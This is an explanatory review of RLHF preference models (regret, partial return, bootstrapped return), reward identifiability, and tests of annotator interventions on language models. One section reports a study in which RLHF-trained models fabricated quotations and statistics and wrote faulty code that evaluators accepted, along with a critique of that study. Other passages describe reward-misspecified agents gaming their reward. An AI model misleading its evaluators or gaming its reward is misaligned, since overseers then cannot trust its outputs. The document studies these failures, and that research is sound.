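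To see how often this matters, Knox and colleagues compared two methods. One treated the estimates as rewards and planned ahead, while the other took the highest-scoring action each time. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. The researchers had predicted which would do better based on whether the best loop's total was positive or negative, and they were right in 73 of those 75 runs. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

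One correction subtracts the highest estimate in each situation from every estimate there, which restores the maximum of zero. In the same 90 grid worlds, this removed the differences between the two methods. Knox and colleagues still advise against it in practice, because it could change which behaviour is best if people had actually judged by partial return. The correction is therefore safe only if the developer knows which rule people followed.

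As a more cautious remedy, they suggest extending segments that end early with extra moves worth zero. This helps determine the constant under either rule. In their simulations, it brought the maximum in each situation closer to zero but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing often remains.

A change in the environment can do more damage. Suppose the developer has learned the optimal advantage of each direction from each square, and then a barrier closes the only short road to the destination. A van that drives into the barrier stays where it is, but the learned reward for that move is still zero because it used to be the best move. The detour begins with moves that score below zero, so a policy trained on the learned reward will keep driving into the barrier forever. A policy trained on the real reward would take the detour, since every push against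 the barrier loses a point and arriving is still worth 50. This failure would happen even if the learned advantages were exact, because they were optimal for the map before the barrier appeared.

### How much the wider theorems prove

Regret and partial return are only two of the rules people might follow. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what anyone could infer about preferences if the rule could be anything. They represent a person as a reward function and a planner, a process that turns the reward into behaviour. Even someone who knew the person's behaviour and environment completely could not rule out any reward function, because each one produces exactly that behaviour when paired with some planner. For example, one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

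The damage could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann, building on earlier work by Everitt and co-authors, show that for any policy an AI system follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. For example, the person might value nothing and act this way regardless, or value taking exactly the actions they take. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a similarly simple explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it. Similarly, in comparisons, an annotator whose values are the game's rewards with the signs reversed, and who favours the path with the lower total by those values, gives the same labels as a sensible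 annotator.

The proof that any reward is possible is trivial and hard to dispute. The claims about simplicity are less certain, because they measure it by the length of the shortest computer program in a language that the paper can describe only as reasonable. The paper conjectures, with informal arguments, that a sensible account of a person would be more complex than the absurd ones. It concludes that inferring values requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people value or how rational they are that observation alone cannot supply.

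Developers make such assumptions whenever they choose a preference model, and they can reasonably rule out an annotator whose preferences are all reversed. But regret and partial return are both plausible accounts of how someone might compare two paths, and people can learn to use either, so developers can't rule out one of them in the same way.

Other theorems assume that the rule linking rewards to data is known, and establish what remains uncertain about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function from rewards to data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of it can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless for a particular purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. The analysis covers finite environments and unlimited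 data.

The same test applies when it is unclear whether people judge by regret or partial return. This ambiguity is harmless for finding the best policy on an unchanged map, provided that the data determine the constant for each move, but it can lead to disastrous plans on a changed map. It also prevents a developer from telling whether an intervention made people switch rules. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source, so a better analysis of the same labels would not resolve the ambiguity.

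In the 2022 paper that introduced the regret model, Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels based on regret identify a reward equivalent to the real one, and that labels based on partial return fail to do so in several settings. This is a good reason to choose regret as a target model. But the proof assumes that people judged by regret, so a developer needs separate evidence of that before relying on the result.

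Another problem is misspecification, which means assuming the wrong rule. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a method as tolerating misspecification if the learned reward is still good enough for its purpose when the data come from a different rule than the learner assumed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for tolerating such errors. These conditions are for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour, so they do not automatically apply to comparisons. The definition does apply, and the two possible mistakes differ under it. Knox and colleagues showed that assuming partial return when people judge by regret can still lead to the right policy. The reverse mistake has no such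 guarantee, since there may be no reward that fits.

Simulations suggest that assuming the wrong rule for how people choose can do more harm than their irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards from their behaviour. The inference was far worse when the learner treated everyone as approximately rational than when it modelled their biases correctly. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and settled for a nearby reward because a distant one was beyond that range. A learner that assumed good planning inferred that the distant reward could not be much better.

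This supports the idea behind elicitation interventions, because it suggests that a flawed rule can be useful if people follow it and the learner is given that rule. But the simulated learner was given the correct rule, whereas developers who train annotators have to find out whether the training worked.

#### Whether a small error in the rule can do great harm

No intervention will make people follow a target model exactly, so it matters how much a small deviation can distort the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives an alarming result and a reassuring one, both for rewards learned from demonstrations.

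The alarming result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to fire a rocket engine. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person, there is a true model whose difference from the assumed one is arbitrarily small in every situation, but which gives the inferred reward a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The proof relies on the two models differing at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

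For the reassuring result, Hong and colleagues assume that one true reward is identifiable and that the probability of each action varies smoothly with the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

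where c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. The error in the model is a standard distance between probability distributions, the KL divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

They tested this in three grid worlds with simulated biases and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. For one test, they recorded ten people playing and built a model that imitated them. The people often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As they moved their assumed model of the players from nearly perfect play towards the imitation, the researchers inferred the landing pad's position more accurately.

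The result supports reducing mismatch, for example by training annotators. But it doesn't guarantee that better conformance brings a better reward, because the inequality only limits how large the error can be, and the actual error can rise while that limit falls. For comparisons, a similar guarantee would also require that every possible change in the reward affect at least one pair. The partial return experiment violated that condition because early endings were missing.

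A developer also could not check the guarantee from labels. The average error on the right-hand side is calculated at the true reward, and assuming identifiability sets aside the ambiguity that makes regret and partial return hard to tell apart. Hong and colleagues say they treat identifiability as a separate question. They also give a simple navigation example where the smoothness condition fails, and warn that someone who relies on the guarantee when it does not apply could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

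### Ways to narrow the possibilities

The two annotators are equivalent only if the reward is flexible enough to represent the optimal advantages, so a developer can break the equivalence by allowing only simpler rewards. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, the learned and assigned rewards were both weighted sums of features. If the features are things like coins and road surfaces, no set of weights can reproduce the optimal advantages, which depend on the direction of the destination. Labels based on regret would then fit the regret model better.

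This restriction also complicates the researchers' explanation of why regret-trained labels worked well under partial return, because a weighted sum of such features could only approximate the optimal advantages.

But limiting the reward is an assumption about what people value. The annotator who really does dislike driving the wrong way would count as judging by regret. The restriction is also easier to justify in a game whose designer has listed everything that matters than in poetry. Nobody has such a list for poetry, so a developer would normally use a large neural network as the reward model.

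Collecting comparisons in several environments is more promising. When the barrier closes the road, the annotator who judges by regret will start to approve of the detour, while the one who dislikes moving away from the destination will still dislike it. If the developer assumes that people's values stay the same from map to map, a single reward must explain all the labels, and the developer can tell the two annotators apart. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced ambiguity in a similar way. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain, because they allow any planner, but choosing between two named rules is much easier. The difficulty is the assumption about values, because if the reward may differ from map to map, partial return can again explain the same labels as regret.

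Other kinds of feedback may also help. Several of the studies that Skalse and colleagues cite combine comparisons with demonstrations, since each can reveal something about the reward that the other doesn't. But each also needs its own assumption about how people turn values into behaviour, and a mistake in either assumption could distort the result. Asking annotators how they decided is also worth doing, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

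Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting labels under two target models. In their lottery example, someone judging by partial return will say that winning is better than losing, while someone judging by regret will say that buying the ticket was a bad decision. The two answers provide complementary information. The researchers suggest this approach as future work and have not tested it.

With two such sets of labels, the developer could also run a check without a known reward. They would fit a reward to the labels from people trained on partial return, compute the optimal advantages under that reward, and use them to predict the labels from people trained on regret. This requires enough early endings to determine the constant for each move, and a task simple enough that the developer can compute the best behaviour. A good prediction would be hard to explain unless both groups had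 applied their rules with similar values.

The prediction could be good even if partial return training had no effect. If everyone judged by regret anyway, the reward fitted to that group's labels would be the optimal advantages. When optimal advantages are used as a reward, the optimal advantages for that reward are the same values, so they would predict the other group's labels perfectly. But the two groups would then answer alike, so the developer should also require their labels to differ. Someone could try a rough version of this test now with the published labels from the two trained groups in the delivery game. Both groups had learned the same table of points, so success there would not show whether people can do the same with values of their own.

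## Whether the preference models still differ when the task is judging a language model

Steering annotators from one preference model to another can help only if the two models predict different choices. They often did in the grid worlds, because most paths stopped partway through a game. Chatbot annotators usually compare two complete replies to the same prompt, and in that case the two models predict the same choices.

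### Two replies to one prompt

Suppose one reply has a reward of 3, the other has a reward of 1, and the best possible reply would earn 5. The partial returns are 3 and 1, and the regrets are 2 and 4. Each pair differs by 2, so both models predict that the annotator will choose the first reply with probability 0.88. The best possible reward cancels out when the regrets are compared, so its value does not affect the probability. Change in expected return also gives 0.88, because both replies start from the same prompt and nothing follows them.

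According to Knox and colleagues, the regret model reduces to the partial return model when both segments start in the same situation, run to the end of the task, and contain only actions with one possible outcome. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet this condition even if we treat each reply as a sequence of several hundred tokens, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same result.

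An intervention that moves people from partial return to regret then has nothing to change. Asking "Which reply reflects better decision-making?" might still shift the labels, perhaps by making people care more about a reply's reasoning than its tone, but these interventions are not meant to change what people value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF for language models concerns single-step decisions, where the preference models are effectively the same. They expect their approach to be most useful for longer tasks.

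The preference models would again make different predictions if annotators compared replies to different prompts. Suppose one reply is worth 3 and the best possible reply to its prompt is also worth 3, so its regret is 0. Another is worth 4, but the best possible reply to its prompt is worth 10, so its regret is 6. Under the partial return model, an annotator prefers the second reply with probability 0.73, while under the regret model, an annotator prefers the first with probability above 0.99.

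### Conversations and unfinished transcripts

The preference models also differ again when the conversation continues after the reply. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord but doesn't mention the country. One reply guesses the country and gives general advice, while the other asks where the user lives. The question provides almost no help by itself, but it may lead to better advice later in the conversation.

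Knox and colleagues point out that developers trained chatbots such as ChatGPT and Sparrow for multi-turn conversations by maximising the score of each reply separately, as though the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if annotators judge by partial return, because it ignores every later reward. But if annotators judge by regret, the learned score is the optimal advantage, which already takes the rest of the conversation into account. The reply with the highest score is then the best one to give, so the training method makes sense.

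The code is the same under both interpretations, but the choice between them matters when a developer wants a reward that still works after circumstances change, or wants the system to learn from how whole conversations turn out. Knox and colleagues think regret is the better assumption in these cases, but the known algorithm has to estimate the best possible behaviour under a reward that changes at every training step. They describe this as a research challenge for tasks as complex as those given to language models.

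The preference models can disagree outright when annotators judge unfinished work by an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps. In a made-up example, an agent has to repair a program with three faults. Each repair earns 5 points and each step loses 1. A repair takes five steps without automated tests and two with them, and writing the tests takes five steps. An annotator sees the first five steps of two attempts.

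| | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| First five steps | Writes the tests | Repairs one fault |
| Reward so far | −5 | 0 |
| Most still obtainable | 9 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 |
| Regret (4 minus the sum) | 0 | 3 |

Partial return predicts that the annotator will choose B with probability above 0.99, while regret predicts that they will choose A with probability 0.95. An intervention that moved annotators from one rule to the other would reverse most labels on pairs like this one.

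### Whose continuation counts

Transcript A has 9 points still obtainable only if the agent makes good use of its tests. If this agent will need five steps per repair with or without them, continuing from A gains 15 points and loses 15, so A's total is −5. Continuing from B also breaks even, so B's total stays at 0. The annotator should then prefer B by 5 points. Writing the tests is worthwhile only if they cut each repair to three steps or fewer.

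The regret model always assumes the best possible continuation. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators instead imagine what this particular agent would do next. Its preference model has the same form as the regret model, but measures each action's advantage under the policy the annotator imagines. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If annotators prefer it because they assume perfect driving, and the trained car drives poorly, the car may go over the edge.

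They also say what annotators ought to believe. For a fixed set of pairs, the ideal belief is one whose labels produce the best agent that any labelling of those pairs could produce. This is a belief in perfect behaviour only if the labels are unlimited and free of noise and the agent is able to behave perfectly. When one of the annotator's estimates of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ,

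loss in expected return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each later step compared with the one before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost at most 10. The proof assumes noiseless choices between single moves and an agent that follows every preference exactly. It is also hard to apply, since nobody knows before training how good the agent will be, and Dandekar and colleagues accept that holding the ideal belief may require knowledge no annotator has.

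The idea was tested on simulated annotators in a grid world where a goal added 200 points and each of two cliff squares subtracted 200. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the annotators' assumption about that share could be right or wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Agent's random moves | Annotators assume the true share | Annotators assume no random moves |
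|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 3.11 |
| 30% | −3.70 | −4.07 |
| 50% | −7.36 | −8.45 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four cases, but assuming perfection was never more than about 1.1 points worse than the best. Underrating a perfect agent did more harm, as its return fell from 7.92 to 1.71 when annotators assumed that 30% of its moves were random. In this small test, the regret model's unrealistic assumption of perfection was fairly safe.

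#### Changing what people believe about a car

Dandekar and colleagues then tried to change the beliefs of real people. They randomly assigned Prolific participants to watch a simulated car driving well, watch one drifting across lanes and crashing, or watch no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error.

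Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped a few more to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video. The researchers averaged each person's answers before running the test, so each person counted once.

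The crash video's effect is hard to interpret. Participants' written comments, which GPT-4 rated for sentiment, showed a lower opinion of the car's ability after the crash. But watching a crash could also make someone care more about safety, and without an assigned reward the researchers could not separate the two effects. The study also didn't train a car on the labels, so it doesn't show whether doing so would improve the car's driving.

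Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them its current behaviour while they label. With a coding agent, this could mean letting annotators watch several complete runs before they judge unfinished ones. This seems a sensible precaution, though it could backfire if training will soon make the agent much better than its current behaviour suggests.

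### Separating goals from mistaken beliefs

Annotators can also be wrong about the task itself. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The annotator mistakenly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer a path to the left. An algorithm that uses the real map and assumes the annotator judges by regret will infer that they value something at the left edge.

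Marklund and Van Roy propose a preference model called bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own estimate of what will follow to the rewards inside the segment:

S = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + V̂(end)

This resembles change in expected return, except that V̂ is the person's belief, which may be wrong. The algorithm learns both the reward and V̂ from the labels. In the treasure example, V̂ contains the mistake about the map, and the learned reward still describes someone who wants the treasure.

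They prove that this separation works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences between complete futures. The second is that the person has one consistent picture of how events unfold, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. If both axioms hold, and a reward and V̂ together reproduce all the person's choices between segments, then that reward ranks complete futures correctly.

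The theorem also requires that the effects of any segment eventually fade. This fits agents poorly, because they can do things with lasting effects, such as permanently deleting a customer's records. The theorem concerns preferences over every possible pair of segments, while a developer has a limited number of noisy labels.

Instead of trying to influence annotators, a developer could assume that they judge by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy show that this assumption recovers a suitable reward even if people actually judge by partial return, and also if they judge by regret, provided that they and the agent share correct beliefs about the task. But assuming partial return or regret can give the wrong reward when people judge by bootstrapped return. A developer who used the bootstrapped return model would have less reason to train people not to guess about the future, but would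 have to learn a second function from the same labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left this model for future work, so their experiments don't show whether people can learn to follow it more closely.

Ignoring people's guess about what will follow can be far more harmful than the results on optimal advantages suggest. Mistaking exact optimal advantages for rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a reward model that scores situations instead of actions. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider what will follow, the steps differ only in how promising the next situation is. An algorithm that assumes people judge by partial return then learns to treat that promise as the reward.

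In their example, the agent can reach a goal only through an intermediate situation where it loses points, and it must then wait a long time for another chance. If the goal is worth 100 points, the intermediate situation loses 1 point per step, and the wait averages 50 steps, going round this loop earns about 1.9 points per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate situation 5 points, staying there forever scores 5 per step on the learned reward, while the loop scores about 2. The agent therefore stays and actually loses a point at every step, which is the worst any policy could do. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit, even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst outcome.

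In the coding example, annotators might prefer transcript A because tests make later repairs easier. A reward model that scores the state of the program could learn to value tests in themselves and reward them at every step, so the agent might earn a high reward by leaving the faults unrepaired. A model that scored actions by their optimal advantage would score each of those idle steps negatively. Marklund and colleagues argue only intuitively that the problem arises in realistic tasks, and leave a more general theorem to future work.

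### A regret method tested on language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining where it will lead and comparing that outcome with what the model could have done instead. Their method, RePO, brings this idea of regret into language-model training. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model.

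DPO makes the preferred reply more likely, relative to an earlier version of the model, and the rejected reply less likely. RePO adds a term for what comes after each step. It defines regret as the value of behaving optimally minus the value of taking this step and then continuing as the model that wrote the text would. Ordinary regret instead assumes an optimal continuation after the step.

In practice, RePO's score for each step has two parts. The first is how much more likely the model being trained is to take that step than the earlier version was. The second is how likely the model being trained is to produce the rest of the text, compared with the model that wrote it. A variant, RePO_det, works when nobody knows which model wrote the text.

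Kim and colleagues' first test, which they call human preference alignment, used labels from a language model instead of people. Four language models answered about 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. Other language models judged the trained systems. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for answer length, the smaller model won 36.6% of its comparisons when trained with RePO and 23.9% when trained with DPO. The strongest competing method was KTO, which accounts for people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. RePO beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, at both model sizes.

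For the mathematics test, a program labelled solutions by checking their final answers. RePO beat DPO on most of the benchmarks, but KTO beat RePO on all five with the larger model. The comparison favoured RePO because the researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO_det, and chose a learning rate ten times the one they used for every other method.

Another experiment seems closer to how people judge unfinished work. Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete version was preferred. The smaller model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.6% to 77.7% with DPO and hardly changed with RePO. The researchers conclude that RePO already has a human-like preference for finished reasoning. But they constructed these labels themselves, and elsewhere they report 77.3% for DPO on the same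 benchmark without the extra pairs, which would make the gain less than half a point.

RePO may be a good training method, but its results provide little evidence about whether annotators judge language models by regret or could learn to. Apart from the shortened solutions, the training pairs were complete replies to the same prompt, where ordinary regret and partial return coincide. Any advantage must therefore come from RePO's own definition of regret or from its training settings.

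### The longer the task, the harder the judgement

Steering people between preference models would matter most for long, unfinished tasks, where people would also find regret hardest to work out. Regret training may have tired people even in the grid worlds, where they could see the whole map. To calculate regret for the first fifty steps of a software project, someone would have to know the best way to complete it, and developers often want an agent because they don't know that.

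Annotators could judge by intuition, as untrained people seemed to do when judging the grid worlds. Their intuitions about a coding agent would depend on how well they understood the code and what they expected the agent to do next. Partial return is easier to apply, but in the example, using it would mean preferring the agent that skips the tests.

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by waiting for the agent to finish. If two completed attempts began from the same request and chance played no part, the preference models agree again. If chance did play a part, partial return and change in expected return still agree, but regret does not count luck. An annotator who cares about what happens after the transcript ends still has to guess, for example, whether a repair that works today will make next month's changes harder.

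It is also unclear how often developers ask people to compare long transcripts. In April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in passing that, to their knowledge, multi-turn interactions had "not yet been widely integrated into training pipelines", but this was not a survey of developers.

Where software can check answers, as in mathematics and coding, developers can train on the results without asking annotators. Kim and colleagues also describe automatic labels for intermediate steps. A program runs the model from a given step to the end several times and counts how often it succeeds. This replaces the annotator's guess about what the model will do from that step on with a measurement. But this method requires a way to recognise success, which open-ended tasks don't have.

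### What could still help with single replies

The three preference models share other assumptions that still apply when the task is a single reply. They assume that each person applies the same reward function throughout. Developers who pool labels from many annotators usually go further and fit one function to all of them. The models also assume that people make more mistakes on close calls than on easy ones, at rates given by the logistic formula.

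Uneven noise can distort a reward even when everyone has the same values. Suppose one annotator is careful and judges as though every difference in reward were twice its real size, while a careless one judges as though it were half. For a real difference of 2, they choose the better reply with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.73. If a developer pools equal numbers of their labels, the average implies a difference of about 1.8. For a real difference of 6, the pooled labels imply only 3.7. The second difference is three times the first but looks only about twice as large, so a reward model fitted to these labels could make the wrong trade-off between a large improvement in accuracy and several small ones in style.

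An intervention could try to get annotators to judge with similar care, for example through practice pairs and feedback. Another could give everyone the same written criteria and check that they apply them consistently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that their methods "may be generalizable" to preference models that include irrationality, risk aversion or uncertainty. Their experiments don't test this, because the models they target differ only in how they score a segment. Dandekar and colleagues tested an intervention aimed at another assumption, but their test concerned beliefs about a car and the effect was small.

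For open-ended tasks, reducing noise in people's choices is probably safer than giving them criteria, because someone who rereads two condolence letters before choosing still uses their own standard rather than the developer's.

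## Language-model experiments that use a substitute for the true reward

Even an intervention that only gets people to read more carefully needs to be tested against some standard. Language-model researchers commonly use four substitutes for the true reward.

| Substitute | What researchers can test with it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer hidden from the annotator | Whether help makes people's verdicts more accurate | Judgements where no answer is correct |
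| A large "gold" reward model treated as the truth | How errors in labels affect training | Whether the gold model reflects what people value |
| Simulated annotators | Which labels would be useful if people gave them | Whether people would give them |
| Experts with more time or tools | Whether quick verdicts match careful ones | Whether the experts apply the right standard |

Hidden answers most closely resemble the assigned reward in the grid worlds, but annotators face a different problem. In the delivery game, people knew the rewards, and the experimenters wanted to know which rule they would apply. With a hidden answer, everyone agrees that the correct reply is better, but annotators have to work out which reply is correct. An intervention can therefore do well on hidden answers by helping people learn facts, without changing how they express what they value.

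### Helping people find a hidden answer

The usual hidden-answer design is called sandwiching. Researchers pick questions that experts can answer but most people can't, let non-experts consult a language model, and compare their answers with the experts'. In an early test, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who discussed questions with a model answered more accurately than the model alone or people without it.

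*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data from that test. On questions of factual knowledge, people whose conversation with the model went beyond one turn were less likely to be right. Some of the gain may have a less encouraging explanation, which is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

To see how well this strategy can work, suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of some two-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Alone, the person scores 70%. If they defer to the model instead of guessing, they score 85%, which is better than either scores alone, even though they haven't caught any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. The advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person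 knows.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on subjects people would know little about. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People first answered alone, then talked to the model and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, meant to keep them from settling on the model's view too early.

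Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer (p = 0.007). This implies that they rejected correct answers more often than they caught wrong ones. People were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, and wrong in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the person contributed little because the model switched to arguing for the correct answer.

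The paired arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. In an exploratory analysis, they helped when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). But people who read them moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the probabilities they stated were less accurate overall (a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). In a second study, people checked a model's long answers online, and half of the people had research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the incorrect ones.

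These results all concern labels. Nobody trained a model on the judgements, so it is unknown whether the paired arguments would have led to a better model. The closest test was a bonus scheme in which Recchia and colleagues showed a language model each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The model's usual accuracy on these questions was 75%. With the best participant's conversations it reached 84.9%, just short of the ten-point gain required for the bonus, but the best of 192 attempts could well be that high by luck.

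### When training changes what people have to judge

Help that makes people judge a model's answers more accurately may stop working once developers train the model on those judgements, because its answers will change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. They distinguished three rewards: whether an answer was correct, whether people approved of it, and the automatic score used in training.

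In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other with a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two replies.

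| Task and training reward | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, people's judgments after training were less accurate than chance. Evaluators said they found the trained model's fabricated quotations and statistics convincing, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

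Wen and colleagues' results suggest that testing an elicitation intervention only on the untrained model's answers is not enough, although they did not test such an intervention themselves. They also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Perfect labels can therefore improve the trained model, but a developer can't infer from this how much slightly better labels would help.

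The results in the first two rows are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiments' code and found that the reward models never saw the passage that the question was about. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which in 86–88% of examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Even a perfect reader would have had to guess in those cases and would have scored about 57% overall. Training therefore had little room to improve the model's accuracy, but it could still make the model more persuasive.

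Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They then cut the passages again and kept the other changes. The model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the training reward rose.

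Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long text either. Limiting the information is a reasonable way to imitate a hurried judge, but their reply does not explain why the model answering the question should see so little of the text. The programming task had milder flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

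The critics repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would judge the repaired model's answers more accurately. The original error rates still describe what happened with those models, but they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF.

The repair turned a failure into a large improvement without changing how people were asked for their preferences. A developer who tested a new wording of the question to annotators and fixed such a fault at the same time could easily, and mistakenly, attribute the improvement to the wording.

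### Reward models treated as the truth

Collecting human judgments for every variation of an experiment is expensive, so researchers sometimes use a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of replies. The researchers fit a smaller reward model to those labels, train a language model on the smaller one, and use the gold model to score the result.

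With a substitute for the true reward, researchers have a known reward for language tasks, like the assigned reward in the delivery game. They can reverse a tenth of the labels, or add noise only to pairs with nearly equal rewards, and measure how much worse the trained model becomes. From this they can estimate how much a given improvement in labels would help the model, if someone can find an intervention that achieves it.

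But a gold model is trained on earlier labels, which people gave in answer to a particular question. If those people overrated long replies, the gold model probably scores such replies too highly as well. An intervention that corrected this bias in annotators would make their labels disagree with the gold model more often, so it would look like a failure in the experiment.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Skywork-Reward-V2* of how closely such a model can match people. They fitted a gold reward model to labels that their annotators had carefully verified, then used it to decide which labels in a large public collection to keep and which to reverse. When people checked samples of the results, they agreed with 84% of the decisions to keep a label and 88% of the decisions to reverse one. This is good enough for cleaning up data. But many elicitation interventions would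 change only a few percent of labels, and an error rate of 12–16% in the gold model could hide such a change or create a false one. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the people, whose own judgments aren't always consistent.

### Simulated annotators

A simulated annotator is a program that chooses between replies in place of a person. In the simplest kind, the researcher specifies a reward and a preference model, and the program chooses at random with the probabilities they give. Researchers can use it to test whether labels that follow a target preference model would lead to a good reward. For example, they could have used simulated labels to discover, before recruiting anyone, that partial return needs pairs in which one segment ends early.

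Researchers can't use a simulated annotator to find out whether people would follow the target preference model, because they have already assumed that in the simulation. For example, the grid-world question about decision-making did not move real people towards the regret model, but it would have looked successful with a simulated annotator programmed to switch to that model when asked the question.

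Researchers can instead base a simulated evaluator on how people behave. Wen and colleagues watched people check programs and found that they typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers' simulated evaluator therefore approved any program that passed the two easiest tests available. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, and higher than the 0.49 between people's verdicts and actual correctness.

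Even so, the simulation only captured how people behaved under one set of instructions. If the instructions had asked evaluators to try unusual inputs, the simulated evaluator would still have used the two easiest tests, so the researchers would have had to watch people again to see whether they followed the new instructions.

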